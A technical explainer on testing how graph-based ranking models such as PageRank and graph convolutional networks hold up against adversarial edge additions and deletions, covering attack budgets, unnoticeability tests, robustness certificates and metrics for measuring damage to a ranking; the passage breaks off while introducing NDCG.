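# Testing how graph-based ranking models withstand adversarial edge changes

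## How links determine a ranking and how an edge change alters it

A graph-based ranking model ranks items by the links between them. Search engines rank web pages this way, and the same methods rank scientific papers, experts and products. Anyone who can add or delete links can therefore move an item up or down. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), which presented Google, already mentions advertisers who set out to mislead automated search engines. A robustness test measures how much such a person could alter the ranking with a small number of link changes.

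A graph represents items as nodes and the links between them as edges. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node; the entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise. Web links have a direction. Researchers often ignore direction in citation data, which makes the matrix symmetric. A node's degree is the number of its edges, and in a directed graph its out-degree $d_i$ counts only the edges that leave it.

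An edge flip adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. *Edge Dithering for Robust Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) represents flips as a matrix added to $A$, with +1 for an insertion, −1 for a deletion and 0 everywhere else. In an undirected graph, each flip sets two entries of this matrix. The target node is the node whose rank or predicted class the attacker wants to change, and the budget $B$ is the maximum number of edges the attacker may flip.

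### Link analysis

Link analysis computes a score for every node from the edges alone. PageRank is the best-known case. Brin and Page describe it through a random surfer who keeps clicking links, eventually gets bored and starts again on another random page. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there. Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, writes the scores as the solution of

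$$\mathbf{x} = \alpha \mathbf{P}\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the scores, which sum to one. With probability $\alpha$ the surfer follows a link; Brin and Page usually set this number to 0.85. The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ holds the chance of each move. From page $i$ the surfer picks one of the $d_i$ outgoing links with equal probability, so $P_{ji} = A_{ij}/d_i$ (a page with no outgoing links needs a separate rule). With probability $1-\alpha$ the surfer jumps, and $\mathbf{v}$ gives the chance of landing on each page. If all $N$ pages are equally likely, the equation for a single page $j$ reads

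$$x_j = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_{i:\,A_{ij}=1} \frac{x_i}{d_i}$$

Brin and Page printed the first term without dividing by $N$, but the scores sum to one only if that division is included. If $\mathbf{v}$ instead puts all its weight on one node, the solution is personalized PageRank, the share of time a walker spends at each node when every restart returns to that node.

The sum over incoming links makes the effect of an edit easy to calculate. Suppose that page $i$ has a score of 0.06 and links to two pages. Each receives 0.85 × 0.06 / 2 = 0.0255 from it. If someone adds a third link to page $i$, and we hold its own score fixed for now, each of the three destinations receives 0.017. The new destination's score rises and the other two fall, even though the links to those two did not change. These changes then spread along the links that leave the affected pages. Their total size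 shrinks to at most $\alpha$ times its previous value at each step, but a single edge change can still alter scores many links away.

### Embedding models

An embedding model gives every node a vector, called its embedding, and sorts the nodes by how similar their vectors are to the vector of a query. A graph neural network (GNN) is one way to get the vectors. It starts from a feature vector for each node, such as a record of the words in a paper, and repeatedly combines each node's vector with those of its neighbors. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the standard simple version, the graph convolutional network or GCN. One layer of it computes

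$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the matrix of features. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the model learns in training, and it transforms every row the same way. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from each node to itself, so multiplying by it adds a node's own row to the rows of its neighbors. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the node degrees, counted with the extra edge. It gives neighbor $u$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\tilde{d}_v}$ in the sum for node $v$, which keeps the sums for well-connected nodes from growing too large. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

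Flipping an edge between $u$ and $v$ thus adds $u$'s row to the sum for $v$ or removes it, and also changes $v$'s degree, which reweights every other row in the sum. A flip's effect does not spread as far as it does in PageRank. In a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, the target's vector does not change if neither $u$ nor $v$ is within two steps of the target.

The last step is the comparison with the query. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, a test of attacks on this kind of search, uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the node's vector $\mathbf{z}$ and the query vector $\mathbf{q}$:

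$$s = \frac{\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert}$$

The node with the highest $s$ ranks first.

### A target with two neighbors

*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) gives a variant of the GCN layer that takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbors. It differs from Kipf and Welling's layer only in the normalization and is simple enough to compute by hand.

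Let the target $t$ have the feature vector (0.6, 0.8) and two neighbors, $a$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = (0, 1). This example omits the learned weights, and ReLU changes nothing because no entry is negative. The embedding of $t$ is then the mean of the three vectors, (0.533, 0.600). Its cosine similarity to the query (1, 0) is 0.533 / 0.803 = 0.664. Two competing nodes elsewhere in the graph score 0.80 and 0.50, so $t$ ranks second. The rank change $\Delta r$ is the rank after the attack minus the rank before it.

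| Edges deleted | Embedding of $t$ | Score | Rank | $\Delta r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.533, 0.600) | 0.664 | 2 | |
| $t$–$a$ | (0.300, 0.900) | 0.316 | 3 | +1 |
| $t$–$b$ | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.894 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | (0.600, 0.800) | 0.600 | 2 | 0 |

Deleting the edge to $a$ demotes the target because $a$ points the same way as the query, while deleting the edge to $b$ promotes it because $b$ is at a right angle to the query. But if $a$ and $b$ have no other edges, they have the same degree, so no rule based on degrees alone could separate the harmful deletion from the helpful one. The effects also do not add up usefully, since an attacker who wants a demotion and uses a budget of two to delete both edges gets none. These results do not depend on using a plain mean. With Kipf and Welling's weights, and no other edges at $a$ or $b$, the starting score is 0.669 instead of 0.664,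 and the score after each deletion is the same as with the plain mean.

The same thing happens in real graphs. Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, in *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, deleted edges in PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, and measured how far the target nodes moved in the ranking. Five random deletions lowered the targets by an average of 13.69 places when the embeddings came from a model named EPAGCL, but raised them by an average of 14.39 places when the embeddings came from another model, GCA. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some edges carry noise and that the embeddings improve without them. That may be so, but the example shows that a deletion can raise a target even without noise, because a genuine neighbor can also pull the target away from a particular query.

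### Kinds of attack

The timing of the edit matters for any model that learns. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, put the attacker's problem as a maximization over the changed graphs $\tilde{A}$ that the budget allows:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with learned weights $\theta$, $X$ holds the features, $y$ holds the correct labels, and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures the damage. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on the clean graph, and its weights stay fixed while the attacker searches for edits. In a poisoning attack, the model is trained on the edited graph $\tilde{A}$, so every candidate edit implies a new training run, which makes the attacker's problem harder. Work on retrieval also uses "poisoning" for edits made before the system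 computes its embeddings, so it helps to check whether the testers retrained the weights. The distinction doesn't apply to PageRank, which has no weights to train.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model. A gray-box attacker knows the data but not the model, and can train a surrogate model on that data to plan edits against the model under attack. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Papers define these categories slightly differently. In Hosseini and colleagues' work, a black-box attacker can observe the target's score after a trial deletion, whereas *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one without access to model parameters or labels.

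A targeted attack tries to change the outcome for one chosen node (or a few, one at a time), while a global attack uses a single budget to damage the results for the whole graph. In a ranking, the attacker must also choose between promotion (negative $\Delta r$) and demotion (positive $\Delta r$). As the example showed, an edge that helps with one can work against the other. A seller might want to promote one product or demote a competitor's, and these are separate tests.

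### What attacks and certificates prove

A node's robustness is the largest number of edge flips it withstands, whichever edges the attacker picks. If an attack changes the node's result with three flips, its robustness is at most two, and it could be lower because a better attack might need only one flip. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, but a failed attack gives no bound, because another attack may find the edges it missed.

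Trying every edit settles the question in the example, where there are only two single deletions to try. Real graphs have too many possible edits for this. Cora, a small citation graph used in many of these tests, has 5,429 links by Kipf and Welling's count, so there are about 39 quadrillion ways to delete five of them. Attackers therefore rely on approximate searches, and a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for seven published defenses of GNN classifiers and found all seven less robust than their own papers had reported.

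A certificate proves that no edit within the budget changes a given output, so a certificate for one flip shows that the robustness is at least one. Together with the three-flip attack, it leaves one or two as the true value. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first such method for changes to edges, again for classifiers. The method uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In the models they cover, a node's score for each class is a weighted sum of class scores from all nodes, and the weights are the node's personalized PageRank values. Finding the worst permitted edit is therefore a PageRank optimization problem. If the smallest margin that any permitted edit can produce is above zero, none of those edits can change the prediction.

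When the only limit is on the number of flips at each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the worst-case margin exactly, and when it is negative, their method also finds an edit that changes the prediction. Adding a limit on the total number of flips makes the problem NP-hard, so they compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound still guarantees that the prediction is safe, but a negative one leaves open whether a successful attack exists. Most certificates cover evasion, and only a few cover poisoning, where the attack happens at training time, according to *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025).

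### Ranks and class labels

Results about classifiers may not hold for rankings, even when the same GNN serves both. Suppose a classifier in the example assigns a node to class 1 if the first coordinate of its embedding is larger and to class 2 otherwise, and that class 2 is correct for $t$. Before the attack, the margin in favor of class 2 is 0.600 − 0.533 = 0.067. Deleting $t$–$a$ raises the margin to 0.6, so a classification test would count it as a failed attack, but it moves $t$ down one place in the ranking. Deleting $t$–$b$ lowers the margin to −0.4 and changes the label, but it moves $t$ to the top of the ranking.

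A classifier compares a node's own scores for a handful of classes (seven in Cora, three in PubMed), and its prediction changes when the margin crosses zero. A ranking has no fixed boundary because the rank of $t$ is one plus the number of nodes that score higher. The boundaries are therefore the rivals' scores, which can lie anywhere. If a rival had scored 0.66, even a tiny loss would have dropped $t$ one place. If the lower rival had scored 0.20 instead of 0.50, deleting $t$–$a$ would not have changed $t$'s rank. The boundaries can also move, so an attacker can demote $t$ without changing its score by flipping edges near the lower rival to raise that rival's score from 0.50 to 0.70.

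This makes rankings harder to certify. Bojchevski and Günnemann's optimization accepts any fixed weighting of the PageRank scores, so a weight of +1 on a rival and −1 on $t$ would give the largest lead that the rival could gain over $t$. Bounding $t$'s rank would require repeating this for every rival, and the bound would be pessimistic, because several rivals might each overtake $t$ under some edit even if no single edit puts them all ahead of it.

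Even so, most published tests concern classification. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), presented as the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, measured the accuracy of node classification, and Mujkanovic and colleagues still call GNN classifiers the most common setup. Models built around retrieval are also tested on classification. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) presents a model that retrieves relevant context for each node instead of relying on its immediate neighbors, and tests it under edge attacks on four graphs. It reports classification accuracies from 56.7 to 84.5 percent, which cannot be used to work out ranks. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* and Hosseini and colleagues do measure ranks, but both attack only by deleting edges.

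## Setting the attacker's powers and the edge budget

A robustness result depends on what the attacker could do. The same model may withstand an attacker who can delete one edge at the target but fail against one who can rewire the whole graph. Before running any attack, the evaluator therefore has to decide which edges the attacker may change, whether they may add edges or only delete them, and how many changes they may make.

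### Which edges may change

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced an attack named Nettack, settles the first choice with a set of attacker nodes $\mathcal{A}$. If $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, an edge may change only if at least one of its ends is in the set:

$$A'_{uv} \neq A_{uv} \;\Rightarrow\; u \in \mathcal{A} \ \text{ or } \ v \in \mathcal{A}$$

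In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for an account he does not control. A hijacked account can still add or cut its own link to the target, so a tester who wants a purely indirect attack has to forbid those edges separately.

This choice determines how many edge changes the attacker must search. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an attacker who may flip any pair has 3,665,278 candidates. One who may flip only pairs that include the target has 2,707, and one who may only delete the target's existing edges has about four on average. Hosseini and colleagues use the smallest of these sets. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* defines its goal over all edges in the graph, but its attack also scores only the edges at the target.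 Mujkanovic and colleagues use a set of intermediate size in one of their attacks on classifiers, which tries every flip at the target or at one of its direct neighbors.

In a ranking, a test that allows only edits at the target also leaves out attacks that demote it by raising its rivals.

### Adding, deleting and who could do it

On the web, the owner of page $i$ controls only row $i$ of the adjacency matrix, which holds that page's outgoing links. They can link to any page but cannot remove other sites' links to a competitor. Similarly, an author chooses what a new paper cites but cannot remove a citation from someone else's published paper. In a social network, either person can usually end a friendship, but starting one may require the other's consent. Attackers can also create new pages or accounts, which an edge budget does not account for. Tests of recommenders often limit the number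 of fake users instead.

Deleting arbitrary links usually requires access to the operator's database. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* calls its deletion attack realistic because small deletions can distort the embeddings, but this doesn't show that anyone could carry out the attack, only that it would do harm. A deletion test is easier to justify as a worst case for missing data, because crawlers and citation databases lose links.

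Allowing only edge additions or only deletions can also hide a weakness. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked defended classifiers, deletions were unusually effective against three of the defenses, while new links to high-degree nodes worked particularly well against another. If attackers could plausibly do both, the test should allow both, and the numbers of added and deleted edges should be reported separately.

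### Writing the budget as a formula

For an undirected graph, a budget of $B$ flips means

$$\sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \le B$$

The condition $u<v$ makes the sum visit each pair of nodes once. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* writes the edge part of its budget this way. Other papers, including Mujkanovic and colleagues, write

$$\lVert A - A' \rVert_0 \le 2B$$

where the left side counts all the matrix entries that differ. The factor 2 is there because each flip of an undirected edge changes two entries. The two conditions permit exactly the same edits. In a directed graph, each flip changes one entry and the factor disappears. Under either formula, moving an edge from one neighbor to another costs two flips, a deletion and an insertion.

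*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* defines the edge budget $B$ by the condition $|E'| - |E| \le B$, where $E$ and $E'$ are the edge sets before and after the attack. Deletions lower the left side, so this condition would let an attacker delete every edge in the graph. A correct version counts the edges that are in one set but not the other, $|E \setminus E'| + |E' \setminus E| \le B$. The error does not affect the results, because the attack itself picks at most $B$ edges.

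### What five percent of Cora means

Many tests set the budget as a percentage of all edges, which makes it depend on how the testers count edges. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, count 5,278 edges in Cora and get a 5 percent budget of 263 flips. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* lists 10,556, twice as many, because it counts each edge in both directions. Kipf and Welling count 5,429 links, probably because they treat two papers that cite each other as two links. Others use 5,069, which is probably the count for the largest connected part of the graph.

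| Edges in Cora | Likely basis of the count | 5 percent, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 5,069 | Largest connected part | 253 |
| 5,278 | Each linked pair once | 263 |
| 5,429 | Each citation once | 271 |
| 10,556 | Each linked pair twice | 527 |

Counting each edge in both directions doesn't change the budget if the tester also counts changed matrix entries, because 527 entries allow the same 263 flips. But a tester who takes 5 percent of 10,556 and then flips 527 undirected edges has changed 10 percent of the graph. Cora is also easy to confuse with Cora-ML, a different graph with 7,981 edges in the version that *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* used, where 5 percent is 399 flips. A paper should print the number of flips next to the percentage.

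### Absolute, relative and graph-wide budgets

An absolute budget gives every target the same number of flips. The two node-retrieval papers use one to five deletions, and how small a change that is depends on the target's degree. A graph's mean degree is its number of edges, counted in both directions, divided by its number of nodes. The table assumes that both papers count each edge twice in all five graphs, as they clearly do for Cora.

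| Graph | Nodes | Edges, both directions | Mean degree | Share of a mean-degree node's edges removed by 1 deletion | By 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 9,104 | 2.7 | 37% | All |
| Cora | 2,708 | 10,556 | 3.9 | 26% | All |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 88,648 | 4.5 | 22% | All |
| CoraFull | 19,793 | 126,842 | 6.4 | 16% | 78% |
| Amazon-Photo | 7,650 | 238,162 | 31.1 | 3% | 16% |

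Five deletions can isolate a typical PubMed node but leave a typical Amazon-Photo product with most of its links. The mean degree understates the effect on most nodes, because a few hubs raise the mean above the degree of most nodes. Results at the same $B$ on the two datasets therefore describe attacks of very different severity.

When the budget is at least the target's degree, any attack that deletes only the target's edges, and deletes as many as the budget allows, removes all of them. A trained attack and a random one then leave the same graph. If their average results differ at a budget of $B=5$, the difference must come from targets with six or more edges or from randomness in recomputing the embeddings. Comparisons of such attacks are hard to interpret unless the paper also lists the degrees of its targets.

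Isolating a node does not always ruin its rank. A page without incoming links gets the lowest possible PageRank score, but a GCN also uses the node's own features. In the earlier example with two neighbors, deleting both edges left the target in second place. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), which introduced Metattack, rules out edits that leave a node with no edges, so a target with $d$ edges can lose at most $d-1$ of them.

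A budget relative to degree allows each target edge flips in proportion to its number of edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues allow up to 200 percent of the target's degree, so a node with ten neighbors and a budget of 70 percent can have seven flips. They chose 120 targets with degrees from 1 to 25 and found that the number of flips needed to misclassify a node usually grows in proportion to its degree. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* also finds high-degree nodes harder to attack, so under an absolute budget, how robust a model looks depends partly on the degrees of the chosen targets. Relative budgets are coarse for low-degree nodes. A node with one edge can only have a budget of 0, 100 or 200 percent, so the tester has to state how other percentages are rounded.

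An absolute budget is the natural choice for estimating what an attack would cost, because someone who pays for each fake link has an absolute budget. A relative budget is better for comparing nodes, since it fixes the share of each node's neighborhood that the attacker can replace.

The budget for an attack on a whole graph is usually a share of its edges, up to 15 percent in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. Gosch and colleagues point out that the attacker can distribute these changes without restriction. With the 263 flips on Cora, equal to one edge in twenty, an attacker could delete every edge of about 67 papers of average degree or use them all on a single paper. A limit per node, on top of the total, prevents this concentration. Testers can also measure damage over a range of budgets and report the area under the resulting curve, so that the result doesn't depend on one budget.

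### Edits that nobody would notice

A budget limits the size of an edit but not how suspicious it looks. Nettack therefore also rejects flips that visibly alter the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. Its test assumes a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-a}$, and estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least $d_{\min}$:

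$$a \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i:\,d_i \ge d_{\min}} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

Nettack estimates one exponent for the clean graph, another for the edited graph and a third for the two lists of degrees pooled together. It then calculates the log-likelihood $\ell$ of each list, which measures how well the power law fits, and combines them:

$$\Lambda = 2\left(\ell_{\text{clean}} + \ell_{\text{edited}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\right)$$

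$\Lambda$ is close to zero when one power-law exponent fits the clean and edited graphs nearly as well as two separate exponents do. Nettack accepts a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. A few flips barely move $\Lambda$, because the edited graph shares almost all its degrees with the clean graph. The same threshold would be very strict for two independent samples from the same power law, which would exceed it 95 percent of the time. The test takes little compute because each flip changes only two degrees, so Nettack can update $\Lambda$ without going through the graph again.

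Researchers still use this test, for instance in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025). Mujkanovic and colleagues omit it because they consider the degree distribution one arbitrary property among many, with no clear connection to a single node's label. They also note that the test hardly weakened Metattack in the original Metattack paper's experiments, and they compare the test to a weak extra defense.

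Gosch and colleagues show that the test can guarantee little. Swapping the ends of two edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, gives $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. Every node keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, but each of the four nodes has had one neighbor replaced. Repeated swaps can rewire the whole graph without changing its degree distribution. In embedding-based search, such swaps could replace a target's relevant neighbors with irrelevant ones.

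One response is to test more properties. *Structack* (2021) also compares the distribution of clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbors link to each other, and calls an attack unnoticeable only if it passes both tests. Other work examines the area around the target instead of the whole graph. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, Nettack tends to link the target to low-degree nodes, which raises the target's degree and centrality. On Polblogs, a denser network, the target tends to gain more neighbors in common with other nodes. An operator who monitors individual nodes might therefore catch an attack that leaves the overall statistics intact.

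To find the worst case, it makes sense to run the attack without these tests and then report how many successful edits would have passed them. Readers can then separate the model's weakness from the strength of the operator's monitoring.

### Edits that change the right answer

Unnoticeability also matters because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues explain, it usually stands in for the assumption that the correct label has not changed. People can see that a slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, but they can't check a citation graph by eye. If an edit changes the correct answer, the model is right to change its prediction.

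Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens on synthetic graphs, for which they could calculate the right answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. A pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.63 percent if they share a class and 0.15 percent if they don't, so the mean degree is about 3.9, as in Cora. Each node also has features drawn from a bell curve around its class average, and $K$ sets the distance between the two averages. At $K=1$, the best possible classifier gets 68.4 percent of nodes right from features alone and 91.7 percent when it also uses the links.

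The Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier, knows the process that generated the graph and picks the most likely class for each node. Gosch and colleagues linked each target to nodes of the other class and checked whether the target's most likely class changed. The table gives the percentage of targets for which it did.

| Budget | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
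| 2 flips | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 flips | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 flips | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 3.4 |
| Target's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 3.2 |
| Degree + 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 9.1 |

The link probabilities explain why so few flips are enough. A link to a class is 0.63 / 0.15 = 4.2 times as likely if the node belongs to that class. Ignoring features, a target with three neighbors in its own class and one in the other has odds of 4.2² ≈ 18 to 1 in favor of its own class. Two more links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class more likely. At $K=5$, the features nearly determine the class and the links have little effect.

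These results led Gosch and colleagues to define a successful attack more strictly, by comparing the model with a reference classifier, here the Bayes classifier. An attack succeeds if both classifiers make the same prediction on the clean graph and the edit changes the model's prediction but not the reference's. Gosch and colleagues call the opposite failure over-robustness, where the edit changes the reference's prediction but not the model's. For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3 percent of the measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4 percent under Nettack.

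The evidence from real graphs is less direct because nobody has a perfect reference classifier for them. On Cora-ML, the GCN's predictions for nodes with a single edge withstood a median of more than ten changes under a weak attack. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant cases but cannot confirm it. On the synthetic graphs, they found that accounting for changed labels did not alter the models' order of robustness under strong attacks but could alter it considerably under weak ones. All of these results concern class labels, and there are no comparable percentages here for ranks.

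### When a ranking should change

PageRank treats a link as support for the page it points to. If a page loses a genuine link, its score should fall, and it should drop in the ranking if another page's score is close behind. An unchanged ranking is therefore not always ideal. A search engine that ignored links would keep the same ranking under every edge attack, but it would also lose any information about relevance that the links provide.

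Whether a ranking should change after an edit depends largely on whether the edit is genuine. When a site withdraws its recommendation of a page, the evidence for that page is weaker. A hacker who deletes the same link from the search engine's database leaves the page as relevant as before, but a model given only the edited graph cannot distinguish the two cases. The Bayes classifier of Gosch and colleagues treats the edited graph as genuine, so it fits the first case better. For forged edits, we can still require that a few links not have an outsized effect.

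The method of Gosch and colleagues suggests one way to separate a reasonable change from fragility. On a synthetic graph, a tester can assign relevance first, generate links from it and calculate the ranking that the edited graph best supports. The difference between the two rank changes,

$$\Delta r_{\text{model}} - \Delta r_{\text{reference}},$$

is the part that the evidence does not explain. Suppose the reference moves the target from 10th place to 14th. A model that moves it to 40th has demoted it 26 places too far, while a model that leaves it in 10th has failed to respond to four places' worth of evidence. The weakness is that real links may not follow the process that generated the synthetic ones.

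On real data, people can judge relevance from the items' content without seeing the links. Those judgments remain valid after an attacker changes the links, so any loss of ranking quality counts as damage. This doesn't work when relevance depends on the links, as in a search for the most influential papers.

With PageRank, one can also calculate directly how much evidence an edit removes. A link from page $i$ contributes $\alpha x_i / d_i$ to its destination's score, or 0.0255 in the earlier example. If the destination's score is 0.051, the link supplies half of it, so a large loss is unsurprising. If the score is 0.255, the link supplies a tenth, but the target may still fall hundreds of places if many rivals have almost the same score. It therefore helps to report the change in score alongside the change in rank. For a GNN, the share of the target's edges that changed is a rough substitute.

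The easiest check is to compare the attack with random flips of the same number and kind at the same target. If the attack does far more damage, the ranking depends heavily on a few edges that an attacker can find. The comparison is useless for deletions once the budget reaches the target's degree, because both then remove all of the target's edges. Random flips also don't show what the right response would be, since the two embedding models that Hosseini and colleagues tested on PubMed moved the targets in opposite directions.

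## Choosing a measure of damage to a ranking

An attack leaves the tester with two rankings, one from the clean graph and one from the edited graph. Many formulas turn that pair into a single number, and they can disagree about whether the attack did any serious harm. Suppose a tester attacks five target nodes, one at a time, and records these ranks:

| Target | Rank before | Rank after | $\Delta r$ | $\Delta r$ / rank before | 1 / rank before | 1 / rank after |
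|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +100% | 1.0000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | +2 | +20% | 0.1000 | 0.0833 |
| 4 | 200 | 190 | −10 | −5% | 0.0050 | 0.0053 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,400 | +400 | +8% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Mean | | | +78.6 | +24.6% | 0.288 | 0.184 |

### Averages of the rank change

Average Rank Demotion (ARD) is the mean of $\Delta r$ over the set $T$ of targets:

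$$\text{ARD} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \Delta r_t$$

In the example, the ARD is 393 / 5 = 78.6. This makes the attack look powerful only because the fifth target fell 400 places, from 5,000th to 5,400th, which few searchers would notice. Without that target, the ARD is −1.75, which means that the attack promoted the other four on average. The median change is +1.

Large changes in rank are easy to cause far down a ranking because many items there have nearly the same score. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) examined the link graph of English Wikipedia, which has about four million pages. More than half a million of them have exactly one incoming link. If we rank pages by their number of incoming links, deleting the only link to one of these pages drops it below all the others with one link, so $\Delta r$ exceeds half a million. In a test with 1,000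 targets, that single page would add more than 500 to the ARD.

Dividing ranks by the length of the list makes graphs of different sizes comparable. A fall of 100 places covers 3.7 percent of Cora but only 0.5 percent of PubMed. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) uses such percentages for learned ranking models. A target far down the list can still dominate the average, since the division shrinks every change on the same list by the same factor. The paper also limits its demotion tests to items from the top 1 percent of the ranking, on the grounds that an attacker has little reason to push down an item already far from the top.

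*Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023), a paper on text search, divides each change by the starting rank instead. This works well for promotion, where no item can gain more than 100 percent, but demotion has no such limit. An item that falls from 1st place to 101st has a relative change of 10,000 percent, so items near the top of the list now dominate the mean, as those near the bottom did before.

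### Demotions, exits and starting ranks

The share of targets demoted is the fraction with $\Delta r > 0$, here three of five, or 60 percent. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* calls this the attack success rate and reports it next to the ARD. Outliers can't distort this share, but it counts a fall of one place as much as a fall of 400. It also needs a baseline, because an edit that moved scores up or down at random would demote about half of the targets ranked near the middle.

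Exits from the top $k$ count the targets that people stop seeing, if people look only at the first $k$ results:

$$\text{exit rate} = \frac{|\{t \in T : r_t \le k,\ r'_t > k\}|}{|\{t \in T : r_t \le k\}|}$$

where $r_t$ and $r'_t$ are the ranks before and after the attack. With $k=10$, one target leaves. That is 33 percent of the three that started in the top ten, or 20 percent if the tester divides by all five, so the report has to give the denominator. A fall from 1st to 10th doesn't count at all, while a fall from 10th to 11th counts fully. Papers on promotion count arrivals instead. *Led to Mislead* (2026), on attacks against text ranking, reports the shares of documents that reach the top 10 and the top 50.

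Both rates depend on where the targets start. In a list of $n$ items, $\Delta r$ must lie between $1-r_t$ and $n-r_t$. A target in first place can't rise, so even random edits will demote it on average. *One Word is Enough* (2026), another study of text ranking, accounts for this by reporting a separate success rate for each interval of about ten ranks from 11 to 100. It omits the top ten because those documents have little room for promotion. A demotion test should include the top ten, and random edge flips at the same targets will show how much of the fall comes from the starting position alone.

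### Reciprocal rank

The reciprocal rank of an item is $1/r$, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages it over the targets. In the example, the MRR falls from 0.288 to 0.184. The first target's drop of one place causes 97 percent of that loss, while the fifth target, which produced the ARD, has almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to average reciprocal ranks, as MRR does. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) attributes to Fuhr the objection that reciprocal ranks only put results in order. The formula treats a fall from first place to second as three times as bad as a fall from second to third, but nothing guarantees that it is. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that such values are legitimate if there is an outside reason for choosing them, and that a measure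 should represent how useful a ranking is to its users. *MS MARCO* (2021), a paper about a large search benchmark, accepts the objection but still describes MRR as the leaderboard's primary measure. Moffat's condition seems right for robustness tests, so MRR suits a system whose users mostly want the first result. The median is safer when nobody knows how users behave. In the example, the median reciprocal rank falls from 0.100 to 0.083.

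### Harm to users' results

So far the formulas have described what happens to the targets. The people who search may lose much less. If an equally relevant rival takes the target's place in the top ten, the target's owner suffers and the searcher doesn't. Measuring the searcher's loss requires relevance grades for the other items too. The usual formula is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, write as

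$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{y_{(r)}}{\log(1+r)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

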